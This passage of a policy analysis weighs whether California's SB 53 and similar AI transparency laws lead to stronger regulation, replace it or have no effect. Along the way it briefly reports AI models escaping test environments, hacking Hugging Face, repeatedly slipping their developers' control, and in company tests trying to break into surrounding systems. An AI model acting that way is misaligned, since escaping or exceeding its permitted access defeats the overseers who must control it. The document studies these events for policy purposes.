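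All this is weak evidence against substitution. It would be stronger if developers and officials had used the review to argue against a binding law and had lost. In the coding scheme, statements that cite the programme belong under "enough", as does an official endorsement of industry self-regulation if the speaker uses it to oppose a mandatory duty. An observer should also record how many developers take part and whether any stop, because the argument that companies already do this is much stronger when all of them take part.

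### Would Congress be replacing weak rules with stronger ones?

The FRONTIER Act has some version of everything that Americans for Responsible Innovation said a federal copy of SB 53 would lack, including verification and emergency powers. Passing it would therefore displace three state laws without locking in the weak rule the group warned about.

The comparison with current state law favours the federal bill on most points:

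| | State laws | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Content of frameworks | Mostly up to the developer | Minimum requirements set by federal rule |
| Audit of compliance | Illinois only, yearly from 2028 | Yearly for large developers |
| Outside judgement of whether safeguards are adequate | None | Ongoing for very large developers |
| Stolen model weights or loss of control | Reportable only after death or injury, unless another category applies | Reportable without any harm |
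| Power to stop a dangerous model | None | Emergency orders |
| Protection for whistleblowers | California and Illinois | None |

The bill text published by Lori Trahan's office (2026) contains other improvements. A developer that redacts a document it publishes would have to send an unredacted copy to the new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, whereas California's officials have no right to see one. The Under Secretary could also issue regulations requiring more information in incident reports. The maximum penalty of $1 million would apply to each day of a violation, so a 30-day breach could cost $30 million. Under SB 53, the limit would be $1 million if a court treated the breach as a single violation.

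The Canary Institute's *Congress moves at tech pace* (2026) reads "loss of control" as covering any model that breaks out of its test environment. On that reading, OpenAI would have had to report the Hugging Face hack within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had happened, and nobody would have needed to settle whether catastrophic risk had "materially" increased. The institute wants the sponsors to write this reading into the definition so that a company can't dispute it.

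Because developers in Illinois will pay their auditors, Bullock expects the auditors to compete by causing them as little trouble as possible. He argues that a federal agency that could grant and revoke auditors' licences could resist this pressure better than a state government can. He also notes that xAI complies with SB 53 by publishing a cursory framework, which federal minimum standards could prevent.

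Changes of position show that some critics of the June draft would accept a federal override if the federal duties were strong and the override narrow. Bullock called the draft the best federal framework so far but thought its broad preemption made it harmful overall. He later praised the FRONTIER Act as "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced" in *What They're Saying*, published by Lori Trahan's office. Public Knowledge, an advocacy group, also went from opposing the draft to endorsing the narrower bill, according to Capitol Releases. Trahan's office chose which statements to publish, so they can't show how widespread the support was.

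Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* criticises the continued preemption and the lack of any route for whistleblowers. State whistleblower protections might survive, because the sponsors' summary does not include them among the three subjects it lists for preemption, but a company could argue that they are preempted as part of the state's reporting system.

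The stronger duties also have gaps. If a verifier finds a very large developer's safeguards inadequate, the developer has 14 days to describe its response, and the verifier then gives an opinion on it. That section penalizes developers for failing to respond or for misleading officials, but not for responding badly. A developer could apparently receive a negative opinion and carry on, unless the danger is imminent enough for an emergency order.

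Another risk is that the states lose their rules and the federal ones don't work. The Canary Institute points out that the bill's override of state rules doesn't depend on the federal duties being in force. If a court struck down the transparency sections, for example as a violation of free speech, the states could still be barred from replacing them. The institute says one sentence could fix this. It also notes that the bill provides no money for the new office and that the Commerce Secretary could appoint its head without a Senate vote. Bullock observed in the summer that the current secretary, Howard Lutnick, had generally been sceptical about AI safety.

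Timing could create a shorter gap, because the Under Secretary would have 180 days to set up incident reporting and developers would not have to register for a year. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute, which supports the bill, wants state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements are ready. Without that change, developers might have no duty to report incidents to anyone for six months.

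These early problems matter less than what states would have done later. Bullock expects states to want stricter rules as models become more dangerous, but by then Congress might still not have updated a law designed for 2026.

As an invented example, suppose state rules provide 3 points of protection in the first year and improve by 1 point a year, while a federal law provides 5 points every year. Over three years the federal law is ahead by 15 points to 12. Over five years the totals are equal at 25, and after that the state total is higher. This is why the June draft's three-year limit was valuable and why its absence from the FRONTIER Act's summary matters. The federal law would remain the better trade for longer if Congress improved it regularly or if states soon stopped improving their rules.

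The FRONTIER Act's rulemaking power might not help much with such improvements. According to the Act's summary, the Under Secretary could raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending, which would free some developers from duties. The summary does not mention lowering them. The Canary Institute has asked for the opposite. If the thresholds can only be raised, rulemaking could use them to loosen the law but not to tighten it, which is the reverse of what people worried about a ratchet would expect.

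Whether states could still go further depends on the kind of rule. The FRONTIER Act's ban on state verification would cover the examiners in New York's proposed RAISE Act 2.0. The New York bill's limits on computing power are not a transparency, audit or reporting duty, so they might survive under the summary's wording, though companies would surely sue. The June draft would almost certainly have voided those limits as rules about development. The narrower FRONTIER Act could therefore allow some of the strictest state measures anyone has proposed while forbidding milder ones.

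The state laws have already influenced these federal proposals. Bullock found that parts of the June draft copied SB 53 almost word for word, and the wish to avoid a patchwork of state laws gave Republicans a reason to negotiate. In *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026), from Jay Obernolte's office, Representative Erin Houchin complained of "fifty different state laws". That would make SB 53 a stepping stone to a stronger federal law through its text and the pressure it created, though nobody has shown that its disclosures contributed. But Lori Trahan wrote that the abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had moved her to support the draft, and in her office's *Trahan, Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, Houchin cited an AI system's escape that week. Much of the movement in Congress might have happened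 without any state law.

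## Measuring developers' safety conduct after disclosure

A transparency law may make AI companies safer even if no other law follows, because a company that has to publish its safety practices may improve them to avoid embarrassment. If all the companies improved enough, a stronger law might be unnecessary, and someone who only counted laws would mistake that success for substitution.

An observer has to check separately whether a company publishes the required documents, whether it does what they say, and whether its practices make harm less likely. A company could pass the first two checks without becoming any safer, by publishing a framework that promises almost nothing and following it exactly.

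### Measures for each question

| Question | Measures | How they can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Does the company publish? | Days from a model's release to its transparency report; number of framework topics covered in specific terms | A prompt report can contain very little |
| Does it do what it says? | Share of checkable commitments that outsiders can confirm; commitments added or dropped between versions | The share rises if the company drops the hard ones |
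| Is its practice safer? | Days of wide internal use before outside testers finish; releases delayed on safety grounds; losses of control per monitored test | Better monitoring finds more incidents |

SB 53 requires developers to publish a transparency report by the day they release a model, so the number of days from release to publication should be zero or negative. A developer that publishes early gives outsiders time to object before the release.

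For outside testing, the date a company starts using a model widely internally matters as much as the release date. The *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce extreme risks from technology, graded nine AI companies. Only OpenAI disclosed the timing of its outside testing relative to internal use, and it said the testers had finished after a period of broad internal use. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that assessors from four outside organisations would work inside the company, under rules on conflicts of interest and publication. If they see models before most employees do, the time between the start of broad internal use and the end of outside testing should shrink.

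Small improvements in safety are hard to see in incident counts, even though these seem the most direct measure. California's attorney general says OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times. If such incidents are independent, chance typically moves a yearly count of 80 by about √80, or 9, while a real improvement of 10% would mean only 8 fewer incidents. OpenAI has also expanded its monitoring since the summer, so it may find more incidents even if fewer happen. An observer should divide the count by the number of monitored tests and note when the monitoring changed.

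### Why the law rewards vague promises

SB 53 makes large developers follow their own frameworks, which gives them a reason to promise less. A company that breaks a promise now risks a fine and a lawsuit as well as bad publicity. It can reduce that risk by keeping its promises better or by making promises that are easier to keep.

In an invented example, a specific safety promise earns a company 2 points of goodwill a year, and the company sees a 20% chance of having to break it. If the company would lose 5 points by breaking it, the expected loss is 1 point and the promise is worth making. If the law raises that loss to 15 points, the expected loss is 3 points and the company does better to drop the promise. It would still keep a promise with only a 5% chance of failure, because the expected loss is 0.75 points. The company is therefore most likely to drop the promises it expects to find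 hard to keep, and those may be the ones that would have restrained it most.

This also distorts the measure of compliance. A company that makes ten specific promises and keeps eight has a compliance rate of 80%. If it rewrites its framework to contain four promises and keeps them all, its rate rises to 100%, even though it now takes four promised precautions instead of eight.

The law limits this incentive a little by requiring a company to publish and justify any material change to its framework, so critics can see what it has dropped.

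Companies can also keep their detailed promises out of the document they write to comply with the law. Anthropic keeps such promises in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic (2026) calls voluntary. On 28 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework explaining how it meets SB 53 and the EU's code of practice. OpenAI described its older Preparedness Framework as including practices that go beyond legal requirements.

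If the new document is the only one SB 53 obliges OpenAI to follow, a dispute like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex might no longer fall under that obligation. No court has ruled on whether a company can choose which of its documents counts. SB 53's ban on misleading statements and older consumer law could still apply to the voluntary document.

The legal documents have some substance. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic's sets capability thresholds in four areas of risk, each tied to a safety argument the company must make. However, it mainly covers models the company has released to outsiders, and the Hugging Face attack came from models being tested internally.

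### How frameworks changed after January 2026

To compare two versions of a framework, a coder can mark each commitment in the old one as kept, strengthened, weakened, moved to another document or dropped, then list any new commitments. Anthropic makes this easier by publishing marked-up comparisons for most versions, though its list shows none for version 3.0. This omission is unfortunate because *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, which Williams and Freund wrote for the research organisation GovAI, calls that version the policy's most significant update yet.

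| Developer | Last version before SB 53 took effect | Later versions | Main additions | Main weakening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy 2.2, May 2025 | 3.0 in February 2026, then four more by July | Safety roadmap, risk reports, outside review of those reports | A commitment to pause became a conditional promise to consider pausing |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework 3.0, September 2025 | 3.1, April 2026 | Early-warning levels for less extreme risks, higher security standard, governance section | Reviewers consider the pause commitments of earlier versions void |
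| Meta | Frontier AI Framework 1.1, July 2025 | Advanced AI Scaling Framework 2, April 2026 | More detail on how harm could arise, provisions on loss of control | Weaker pause commitment |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework 2, April 2025 | Same version still in use in August 2026, plus the legal document from May | Separate document for legal duties | None found in this period, but several in April 2025 |

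Some of the additions look like responses to SB 53, whose ten topics include internal governance and the risks of internal use. Google DeepMind expanded its framework on both. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside comparison of the two versions, judged the new version better overall but found the governance section thin and outside accountability limited. The EU's code of practice asks for similar material, so the additions can't be attributed to SB 53 alone.

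The law is a less convincing explanation for the cuts, because companies were already making them. In April 2025, months before Newsom signed SB 53, OpenAI removed AI persuasion risk from its Preparedness Framework. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, complained that the new version no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models, which are trained further for a particular purpose (Fortune, 2025). He was happy overall to see the framework updated.

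Separating voluntary safety documents from legally required ones is better evidence of the incentive to promise less, though it might just be a legal drafting choice. The evidence would be stronger if Anthropic or OpenAI later weakened its voluntary document and cited the legal one as proof of safety.

### Weaker commitments to pause

The most important cuts are to firm pause commitments, in which a developer promises to stop training or releasing a model if the dangers exceed what its safeguards can handle. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally, some of them by making a pause depend on what competitors do.

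One argument for such conditions is that if only the most careful company stops, a less careful one may take the lead. But if each company waits for the others, none stops, and one reviewer thought the conditions would encourage a race to the bottom.

The institute gathered public evidence up to 3 June 2026 on 37 indicators in six areas, and sent the nine companies a survey, which five answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew best. Each expert chose how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the experts' grades and kept the individual grades confidential.

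Outsiders therefore can't reproduce the grades, and the institute acknowledges that it has to assume companies' official reports are truthful. The index also isn't neutral about policy. One indicator is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe. Sneha Revanur, one of the seven reviewers, founded Encode, which supports the RAISE Act 2.0.

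These weaknesses matter less for the finding about pauses, because anyone can compare the published texts. But that finding covers only what companies promised and doesn't show what they did when a model became dangerous. It also combines changes from different periods. OpenAI's framework dates from April 2025, so its retreat came before SB 53. Google DeepMind has revised its framework three times since first publishing it in May 2024, and the reviewers compared the current text with "earlier versions" in general. Only Anthropic's and Meta's changes clearly came after the law took effect.

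In *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), Axios took the report to mean that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had established a durable alternative. The companies have kept publishing under SB 53, but the law did not stop them from publishing weaker commitments.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The newest edition of Stanford University's Foundation Model Transparency Index appears to be from December 2025, a few weeks before SB 53 took effect. It scores companies out of 100 on how much they disclose about building and deploying their models, including topics SB 53 doesn't cover, such as environmental impact. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* gives an average of 41 for 13 companies, down 17 points from the year before but up 4 from 2023. IBM scored 95. Stanford University (2025) puts the average at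 40, down from 58.

Part of the fall occurred because the researchers revised the indicators and raised the standard for several of them. Four companies were also new to the index. An observer should compare only the indicators and companies that appear in both editions before concluding that any company became more secretive.

The index is most useful as a baseline. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI concluded that transparency depended mainly on how much each company chose to prioritise it, rather than on industry-wide incentives. A mandate should change that, so if the next edition uses the same indicators, the scores of companies under SB 53 should converge on the topics the law covers and change less on the others.

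Companies also sometimes disclose more when no law requires it. According to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 14 companies wrote reports for the 2024 edition at the researchers' request and disclosed new information in them. Better scores in 2026 could therefore be partly due to the index itself.

### OpenAI's pause on Astra

On 7 August 2026, two months after the Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). A model can reach that level by finding unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and writing working attacks on them without human help. OpenAI paused any internal work on Astra that didn't meet its new security controls.

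OpenAI reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning (a stage of training that rewards a model for good results) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 18 August. According to its *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI restarted that run on 28 August, and by 1 September it had rated Astra Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient for release.

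Stopping is stronger evidence about conduct than any framework, because it is expensive. OpenAI also estimated that its new monitoring uses computing power equal to about 20% of what the monitored models use. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false. In tests based on the Hugging Face attack, an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to get into the surrounding systems 56% of the time, and Astra never did. OpenAI designed and ran these tests itself, so outside assessors should repeat them.

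The delay is hard to measure. OpenAI gave the length of one pause but no original release date for Astra, so outsiders can't calculate how much later than planned the model came out. A company could also call almost any slipped deadline a safety delay. Regulators could fix this by having companies file planned release dates in confidence and record the reason for each change.

It is also unclear whether OpenAI did everything its framework required. The Future of Life Institute lists a halt to development among the framework's requirements at the Critical level, but OpenAI stopped only some work and continued the rest under stricter controls. It may have owed a fuller halt in August if the duty began when it couldn't rule out Critical. If the duty began only when OpenAI confirmed the level, it may not have owed one, because it announced the same day that its safeguards were good enough.

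SB 53 may have contributed to the pause. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI's framework required the slowdown, and a company that ignores its framework now risks breaking the law. But OpenAI first published that framework in December 2023, before SB 53 was passed. Its three announcements about Astra attribute the pause to the model's abilities and the Hugging Face attack, and don't mention SB 53. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had informed the administration voluntarily. The evidence therefore best fits the explanation that SB 53 had no effect, though that could change if a memo surfaced in which OpenAI's lawyers warned that continued training would violate the law.

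Other news from the same summer makes OpenAI's record less clear. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its catastrophic-risk assessment team in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists. The company is also rewriting its Preparedness Framework, according to *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (Axios, 2026). If the new version includes a firm duty to pause, outsiders could hold OpenAI to what it did in August. A weaker requirement would make the August pause look more like a one-time response.

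### What disclosure achieved in other industries

Researchers have measured the effects of disclosure laws on mines, gas wells and restaurants, where the data are much better than for AI developers. The results suggest that disclosure can change conduct, usually modestly.

A 2010 US law required mine owners registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission to include their mines' safety records in their financial reports. Anyone could already find these records on a government website. *The Real Effects of Mandated Information on Social Responsibility in Financial Reports* (Christensen, Floyd, Liu and colleagues, 2017) compared these owners' mines with mines whose owners did not have to report, before and after the law. Citations for safety violations fell by 11% and injuries by 13% relative to the other mines, while labour productivity fell by about 0.9%. This was probably because investors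 paid more attention.

American states began requiring oil and gas companies to disclose their fracking wells and the chemicals they pumped into them at different times. *Internalizing Externalities through Public Pressure* (Bonetti, Leuz and Michelon, 2023) used these staggered dates to study rivers and streams near the wells. Concentrations of salts associated with fracking fell after the mandates, mostly because companies polluted less per unit of production, not because they drilled less. Companies also had fewer spills and used fewer hazardous chemicals. The paper found evidence that disclosure worked by enabling public pressure.

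In 1998, Los Angeles County made restaurants display hygiene grades in their windows. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) compared the county with the rest of California and found that inspection scores rose and hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by 20%. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) re-examined the hospital result and found that the largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had hit Southern California before the grades began, so illness would have fallen anyway. Nearby counties that hadn't changed their grading showed the same drop.

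Ben-Shahar and Schneider argue in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2011) and a later book that most people don't read disclosures, can't understand them if they do, and rarely use them to make better decisions. Legislators keep requiring them because a new disclosure rule looks like action, costs the government little and offends few people. Better regulation may then never arrive, which is close to the substitution prediction.

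Their evidence mainly concerns consumers, such as borrowers faced with pages of loan terms. Disclosures under SB 53 have readers with more expertise, such as the watchdog group that challenged OpenAI over GPT-5.3-Codex. The fracking case is therefore the most encouraging parallel, because a few committed readers can apply pressure on everyone's behalf.

However, AI lacks most of the conditions that made the other effects possible or measurable. Inspectors visit mines and restaurants, and monitoring stations test rivers, whereas AI companies record most of their own incidents. Mine injuries are common enough to count, but an AI catastrophe might happen once or never. Diners can see a restaurant's letter grade in its window and choose to eat elsewhere, but an AI company's 60-page framework gives customers no simple grade. The mine law also brought existing information to a new audience, whereas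 SB 53 mostly requires documents that leading companies had already published on their websites.

The mining results are a reasonable guide, and they suggest that a successful disclosure law might reduce incidents by about a tenth. An observer who expected SB 53 to halve incidents would probably call it a failure even if it worked as well as the mine law.

### Comparing companies inside and outside the law

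The study of mines used a method called difference-in-differences, which an observer can apply to AI companies:

estimated effect = change in companies the law covers − change in companies it does not cover

The second term removes any change that would have happened in both groups anyway. The method works only if the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the law.

The AI Safety Index allows a rough test. Cumming (2025) announced the previous edition on 2 December 2025, just before SB 53 took effect. Of the eight companies in both editions, five are on Winshell's list of companies the law covers and three are not. The table counts each step between letter grades as 1, so a fall from D through D− to F is −2.

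| Company | On Winshell's list? | December 2025 | July 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | C+ | C+ | 0 |
| OpenAI | Yes | C+ | C | −1 |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | C | C | 0 |
| Meta | Yes | D | D+ | +1 |
| xAI | Yes | D | F | −2 |
| Z.ai | No | D | D- | −1 |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | D- | D- | 0 |
| DeepSeek | No | D | F | −2 |

The covered companies fell by 0.4 steps on average and the others by 1 step, so the law's estimated effect is −0.4 − (−1) = +0.6 steps.

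That number is almost worthless as evidence. Of the 56 ways to pick three of these eight companies as the uncovered group, 20 (36%) produce a gap at least as large. The estimate also depends on individual companies, and becomes −0.25 without Meta and DeepSeek. The institute added two indicators and a reviewer between editions, and it gives OpenAI a C+ in its text but a C in its table.

Adding more companies would help but wouldn't solve the other problems. All three uncovered companies are Chinese and subject to different rules, so they are a poor guide to what Anthropic or Meta would have done without SB 53. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with published policies. Seven of them are not on Winshell's list, including Microsoft, Amazon and Cohere, which resemble the covered companies more closely. But some of them may since have trained models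 large enough for the law to cover, so an observer would have to check each one.

Companies also sell much the same model in California, France and Japan, so there is no version unaffected by the law to compare it with. Companies outside SB 53 may still follow the EU's code or copy the market leaders' frameworks, in which case comparing them with covered companies would understate the law's effect. Covered companies started preparing before January 2026, so the December grades may already reflect some of that effect.

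The worst problem is that SB 53 took effect in the same year that models began to find and exploit serious security flaws on their own, and OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. These events most affected frontier companies, which are the ones the law covers. If those companies' security improved more than other companies' in late 2026, the hack could explain the whole difference, much as the end of a salmonella outbreak explained the drop in illness in Los Angeles.

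Two other designs would be more convincing. One is to wait for companies to cross the law's thresholds at different times and see whether each changes its practices soon afterward. The other is to compare topics within a company. If Google's disclosures about catastrophic risk improved by 10 points on a fixed scale and its disclosures about environmental impact, which SB 53 doesn't cover, improved by 2, a general change in Google's openness could not explain the 8-point difference. An incident that made catastrophic risk more urgent still could, as could moving staff from environmental reports to safety ones.

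### What conduct implies for each explanation

The stepping-stone prediction is about later rules, so better conduct supports it only if it gives legislators something to build on. For example, reports under SB 53 might show that OpenAI's 30-minute limit for clearing serious alerts worked. If legislators then required that limit of every large developer, one company's voluntary precaution would have become a better-informed rule. Worse conduct can also lead to new rules, since legislators who noticed that companies were dropping their pause commitments might set minimum standards for frameworks.

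If transparency laws were acting as substitutes, companies' documents would get longer while their practices stayed the same, and politicians would cite the documents as a reason not to act. The split between legal and voluntary frameworks makes substitution easier, because a company can point to full compliance with the legal one.

Developers' conduct would support the ratchet prediction only if outsiders confirmed that developers had behaved well for several years and legislators kept adding duties anyway. The explanation that the laws had no effect gains support if companies improve equally whether or not the laws cover them, or if a company attributes its changes to an incident, as OpenAI did with Astra.

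Good conduct could also remove the need for a stronger law. If companies stop losing control of their models, auditors confirm it, and California leaves SB 53 as it is, an observer should count that as success rather than substitution.

Improvement counts as a success only if it reaches the least careful company, since a single developer could cause a catastrophe. In the summer of 2026, the Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic a C+ and xAI a failing grade. The improvement also has to last. Companies may behave well partly because they fear a stricter law, and if legislators drop that law because of the good behaviour, companies may lose that reason to keep it up. An observer should therefore keep measuring for at least a year or two after a stronger bill fails. If companies then cut back outside testing or promise less in their frameworks, legislators gave up on the bill too early.

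## Weighing the signs together

No single sign settles whether SB 53 is a stepping stone, a substitute or the start of a ratchet, so an observer has to combine several. One way is to estimate how likely each observed sign would be under each explanation, multiply the estimates for each explanation and compare the products. But changing one estimate or adding an overlooked explanation can change which explanation comes out ahead.

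### A worked example

Suppose an observer gives each of the three predictions a one-in-three chance, then considers three findings from 2026. The probabilities in the table are illustrative.

| Finding | Stepping stone | Substitute | Ratchet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another state adds audits | 0.6 | 0.15 | 0.6 |
| The bill's record cites no mandated disclosure | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Another state loosens its law | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
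| Product | 0.09 | 0.054 | 0.072 |
| Share of the total (0.216) | 42% | 25% | 33% |

The first finding is Illinois's audit requirement, which would be surprising under the substitution prediction but not under the other two.

Second, the published debates in Illinois contain no clear case of a legislator relying on a mandated disclosure. This counts only moderately against the stepping-stone prediction, because SB 53 had been in force for less than five months when the Illinois bill passed. The other two explanations get 0.6 rather than 1 because advocates will quote a useful fact even when it changes nobody's mind.

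The third finding is that New York narrowed the RAISE Act. It gets only 0.2 under the ratchet prediction that loosening is rare.

The stepping stone leads the ratchet by 0.09 to 0.072, or odds of 5:4. Fairfield and Charman cite the statistician I. J. Good's view that a move from even odds to about 5:4 is the smallest change in belief that people can reliably judge. The observer should therefore treat the two as tied.

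The figure of 0.2 is also open to challenge, because New York narrowed its law almost as soon as the stricter version took effect. If the observer raises the figure to 0.4, the ratchet's product doubles to 0.144 and the total becomes 0.288. The ratchet then leads with 50%, against 31% for the stepping stone and 19% for the substitute. The ratchet and the stepping stone would tie at 0.25, so the original ranking depended on a difference of five percentage points in one guess.

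### Adding the no-effect explanation

The example so far leaves out the possibility that SB 53 made no difference. Suppose the observer returns to the original figures and gives the three findings probabilities of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.4 if the law had no effect, because public alarm could have revived the old idea of audits and states loosen laws for many reasons. The product is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.12, the highest of the four explanations.

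If all four explanations start out equally likely, the no-effect explanation is now the most likely, at about 36%, followed by the stepping stone at 27%, the ratchet at 21% and the substitute at 16%.

The evidence is the same as before. The earlier 42% was the probability that SB 53 was a stepping stone if one of the three predictions was right. Leaving out an explanation gives it a probability of zero, which no evidence can raise. The odds between the stepping stone and the ratchet are still 5:4, so the first calculation compared those two correctly, but it was a mistake to treat the most likely of the three as probably true.

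Fairfield and Charman recommend that anyone who thinks of a new explanation partway through start again and reassign the prior odds. Those odds affect the result here. If the no-effect explanation starts at 10%, with the rest divided equally among the other explanations, it ends at 16%, but if it starts at 50%, it ends at 63%. One solution is to publish the likelihood ratios and let readers supply their own prior odds.

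Fairfield and Charman work through the case of a 2005 tax reform in Chile, using six observations to compare Fairfield's explanation with three specific rival explanations. They also vary the starting odds and likelihood ratios to see how much the conclusion depends on them.

### Counting one event several times

Multiplying the figures is safe only if each finding adds evidence that the others don't. The Hugging Face hack led to a letter from 15 states, a California investigation and OpenAI's request for a stricter law. Suppose an observer counts the hack and these three responses as four findings, each favouring no effect over a stepping stone by 2:1. The combined odds would be 16:1, but if the responses were almost certain to follow such a hack under either explanation, the correct odds are close to 2:1.

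The state laws also overlap. Davis Wright Tremaine describes the California, New York and Illinois laws as substantially harmonized, so they are not three independent pieces of evidence. Even a single law can appear twice on a list of signs, for example as "a third state legislates" and "a state requires audits". If the observer entered the audit figures twice in the four-way example, the substitute's share would fall from 16% to 5% even though nothing new had happened.

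Fairfield and Charman (2018) show in *The Bayesian Foundations of Iterative Research in Qualitative Social Science* that counting a fact a second time should not change the odds between explanations. Once the observer has taken the fact into account, its probability is 1 under every explanation.

The remedy is to ask how probable each finding would be, given the explanation and the findings already listed. Writing down the event behind each finding makes this easier, because findings from the same event can share one line.

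Even slight overlap between signs can weaken their combined evidence. In *A Fully Specified Bayes Factor Range for Hypothesis Testing and Sensitivity Analysis*, López, Bowers and Gajardo Cooper (2026) imagine a researcher with twelve observations, nine favouring one explanation and three its rival. They treat the twelve as a sample from all the evidence the researcher could have found, and compare how probable a 9–3 split is if most of that evidence favours the first explanation with how probable it is if at most half does. The likelihood ratio is 20.67 if the observations are independent, 13.78 if every pair has a correlation of 0.02, and 2.21 if the correlation is 0.30.

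### Choosing signs after seeing the evidence

Someone who already knows what happened can easily pick signs that support a favourite explanation. The worked example is open to this criticism because all three findings were public when it was put together. An observer could have used California's two auditing laws instead of the Illinois one, and the California laws would have counted against the ratchet because they put no new duties on developers.

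Nosek and colleagues' *Preregistration Revolution* (2017) warns that people easily mistake an explanation made after the fact for a prediction and trust it too much. The remedy is preregistration, which here means writing down the signs, the sources to search and the probabilities before the evidence arrives. Researchers use it mainly for experiments, but *Pre-registration and Results-Free Review in Observational and Qualitative Research* argues that it could also work for much political research. It suits transparency laws well because some of the evidence has a due date. For example, as late as December 2026, an observer could record what each explanation predicts about California's first annual report on critical safety incidents.

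No list of signs can cover every case. For example, "a committee analysis mentions a mandated report" could describe a committee that relies on the report or one that dismisses it as useless. Observers should therefore be free to add signs later, as long as they date the additions and publish the result with and without them.

They also need to decide in advance where to look. López and colleagues suggest setting a rival explanation aside only if, among other conditions, the likelihood ratio is at least 20. In their twelve-observation example, the ratio falls to 20 if the search is just 1% more likely to find a piece of supporting evidence than a piece of opposing evidence.

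### Treating press attention as evidence

A hack may produce hundreds of articles, while a confidential report that changes a senator's mind may produce none. An observer who relies on the news will therefore find evidence that incidents drive legislation much more easily than evidence that disclosures do. Heavy coverage of the Hugging Face hack was likely under all four explanations, so it barely helps distinguish them.

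News reports also repeat one another. Fairfield and Charman describe an informant who tells a researcher in December the same story that a newspaper printed in May. The informant may have read the newspaper, in which case the second source adds little evidence.

The remedy is to trace each article to the vote, filing, testimony or document it is based on, and to score that instead. An article based only on another article gets no score. The amount of coverage is still worth recording as a rough measure of public alarm, which is one of the causes the no-effect explanation proposes.

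### Pooling places that differ

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) describes rules for automated decisions about consumers, not for frontier developers, so Colorado's repeal of a whole law is a less relevant example of loosening than New York's amendment.

Colorado's retreat may not be independent of Europe's either. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) attributes Colorado's to growing concern about overregulation, and treats the EU's delay and the Trump administration's push for preemption as signs of the same concern. If so, the two retreats amount to less than two independent pieces of evidence.

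Pooling can also hide real effects. Suppose the evidence from California favours the stepping stone over the substitute by 4:1, and that from Congress favours the substitute by 4:1. Multiplying the two ratios gives 1:1, which favours neither, even though there is moderate evidence that the law is having opposite effects in the two places.

The remedy is to fill in a separate sheet for each government and each kind of law. Anyone who needs a national figure can give the lowest and highest results across the sheets, which is more informative than an average.

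### Two coders

Having two people score the evidence separately will expose many of these errors. They will probably disagree more on questions that require more judgement. In *The Law of Stop* (2026), two coders classifying AI incidents agreed on 91% of cases in an initial screening, 80% when identifying how someone had stopped the system, and 60% when judging feasibility.

High agreement can be misleading if most answers are the same. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

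kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The coders agreed 91% of the time in the initial screening, but kappa was only 0.47, which implies that they would have agreed about 83% of the time by chance. Chance agreement will also be high on a sheet for a quiet year, because most entries will be "none". Coders should therefore report both percent agreement and kappa.

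People weighing the signs should also keep their disagreements visible. In *AIReg-Bench* (2025), legal experts rated from 1 to 5 how likely AI systems were to comply with parts of the EU's AI Act. One credit-scoring case received scores of 1, 5 and 5. The average, 3.7, would suggest mild confidence that the system complied, but none of the experts expressed that view.

*Mapping the Authorized Boundary* (2026), a study of Australian universities' AI policies, offers a good procedure. The researcher froze the main classifications, and then a second person coded a quarter of the cases without seeing the researcher's answers or reasons. With the same care, scoring what developers publish should be manageable. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025), pairs of volunteers scoring reports on AI models gave the same score 85% of the time and were within one point 96% of the time.

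AI models can help read the documents. In *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026), a model's classifications of AI governance documents matched human coders' on 97 of 100 yes-or-no decisions. But *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) found that the choice of model and prompt could be used to reverse the direction of a real effect in 68% of cases. Coders who use AI should commit to a model and prompt beforehand and check a sample of the results by hand.

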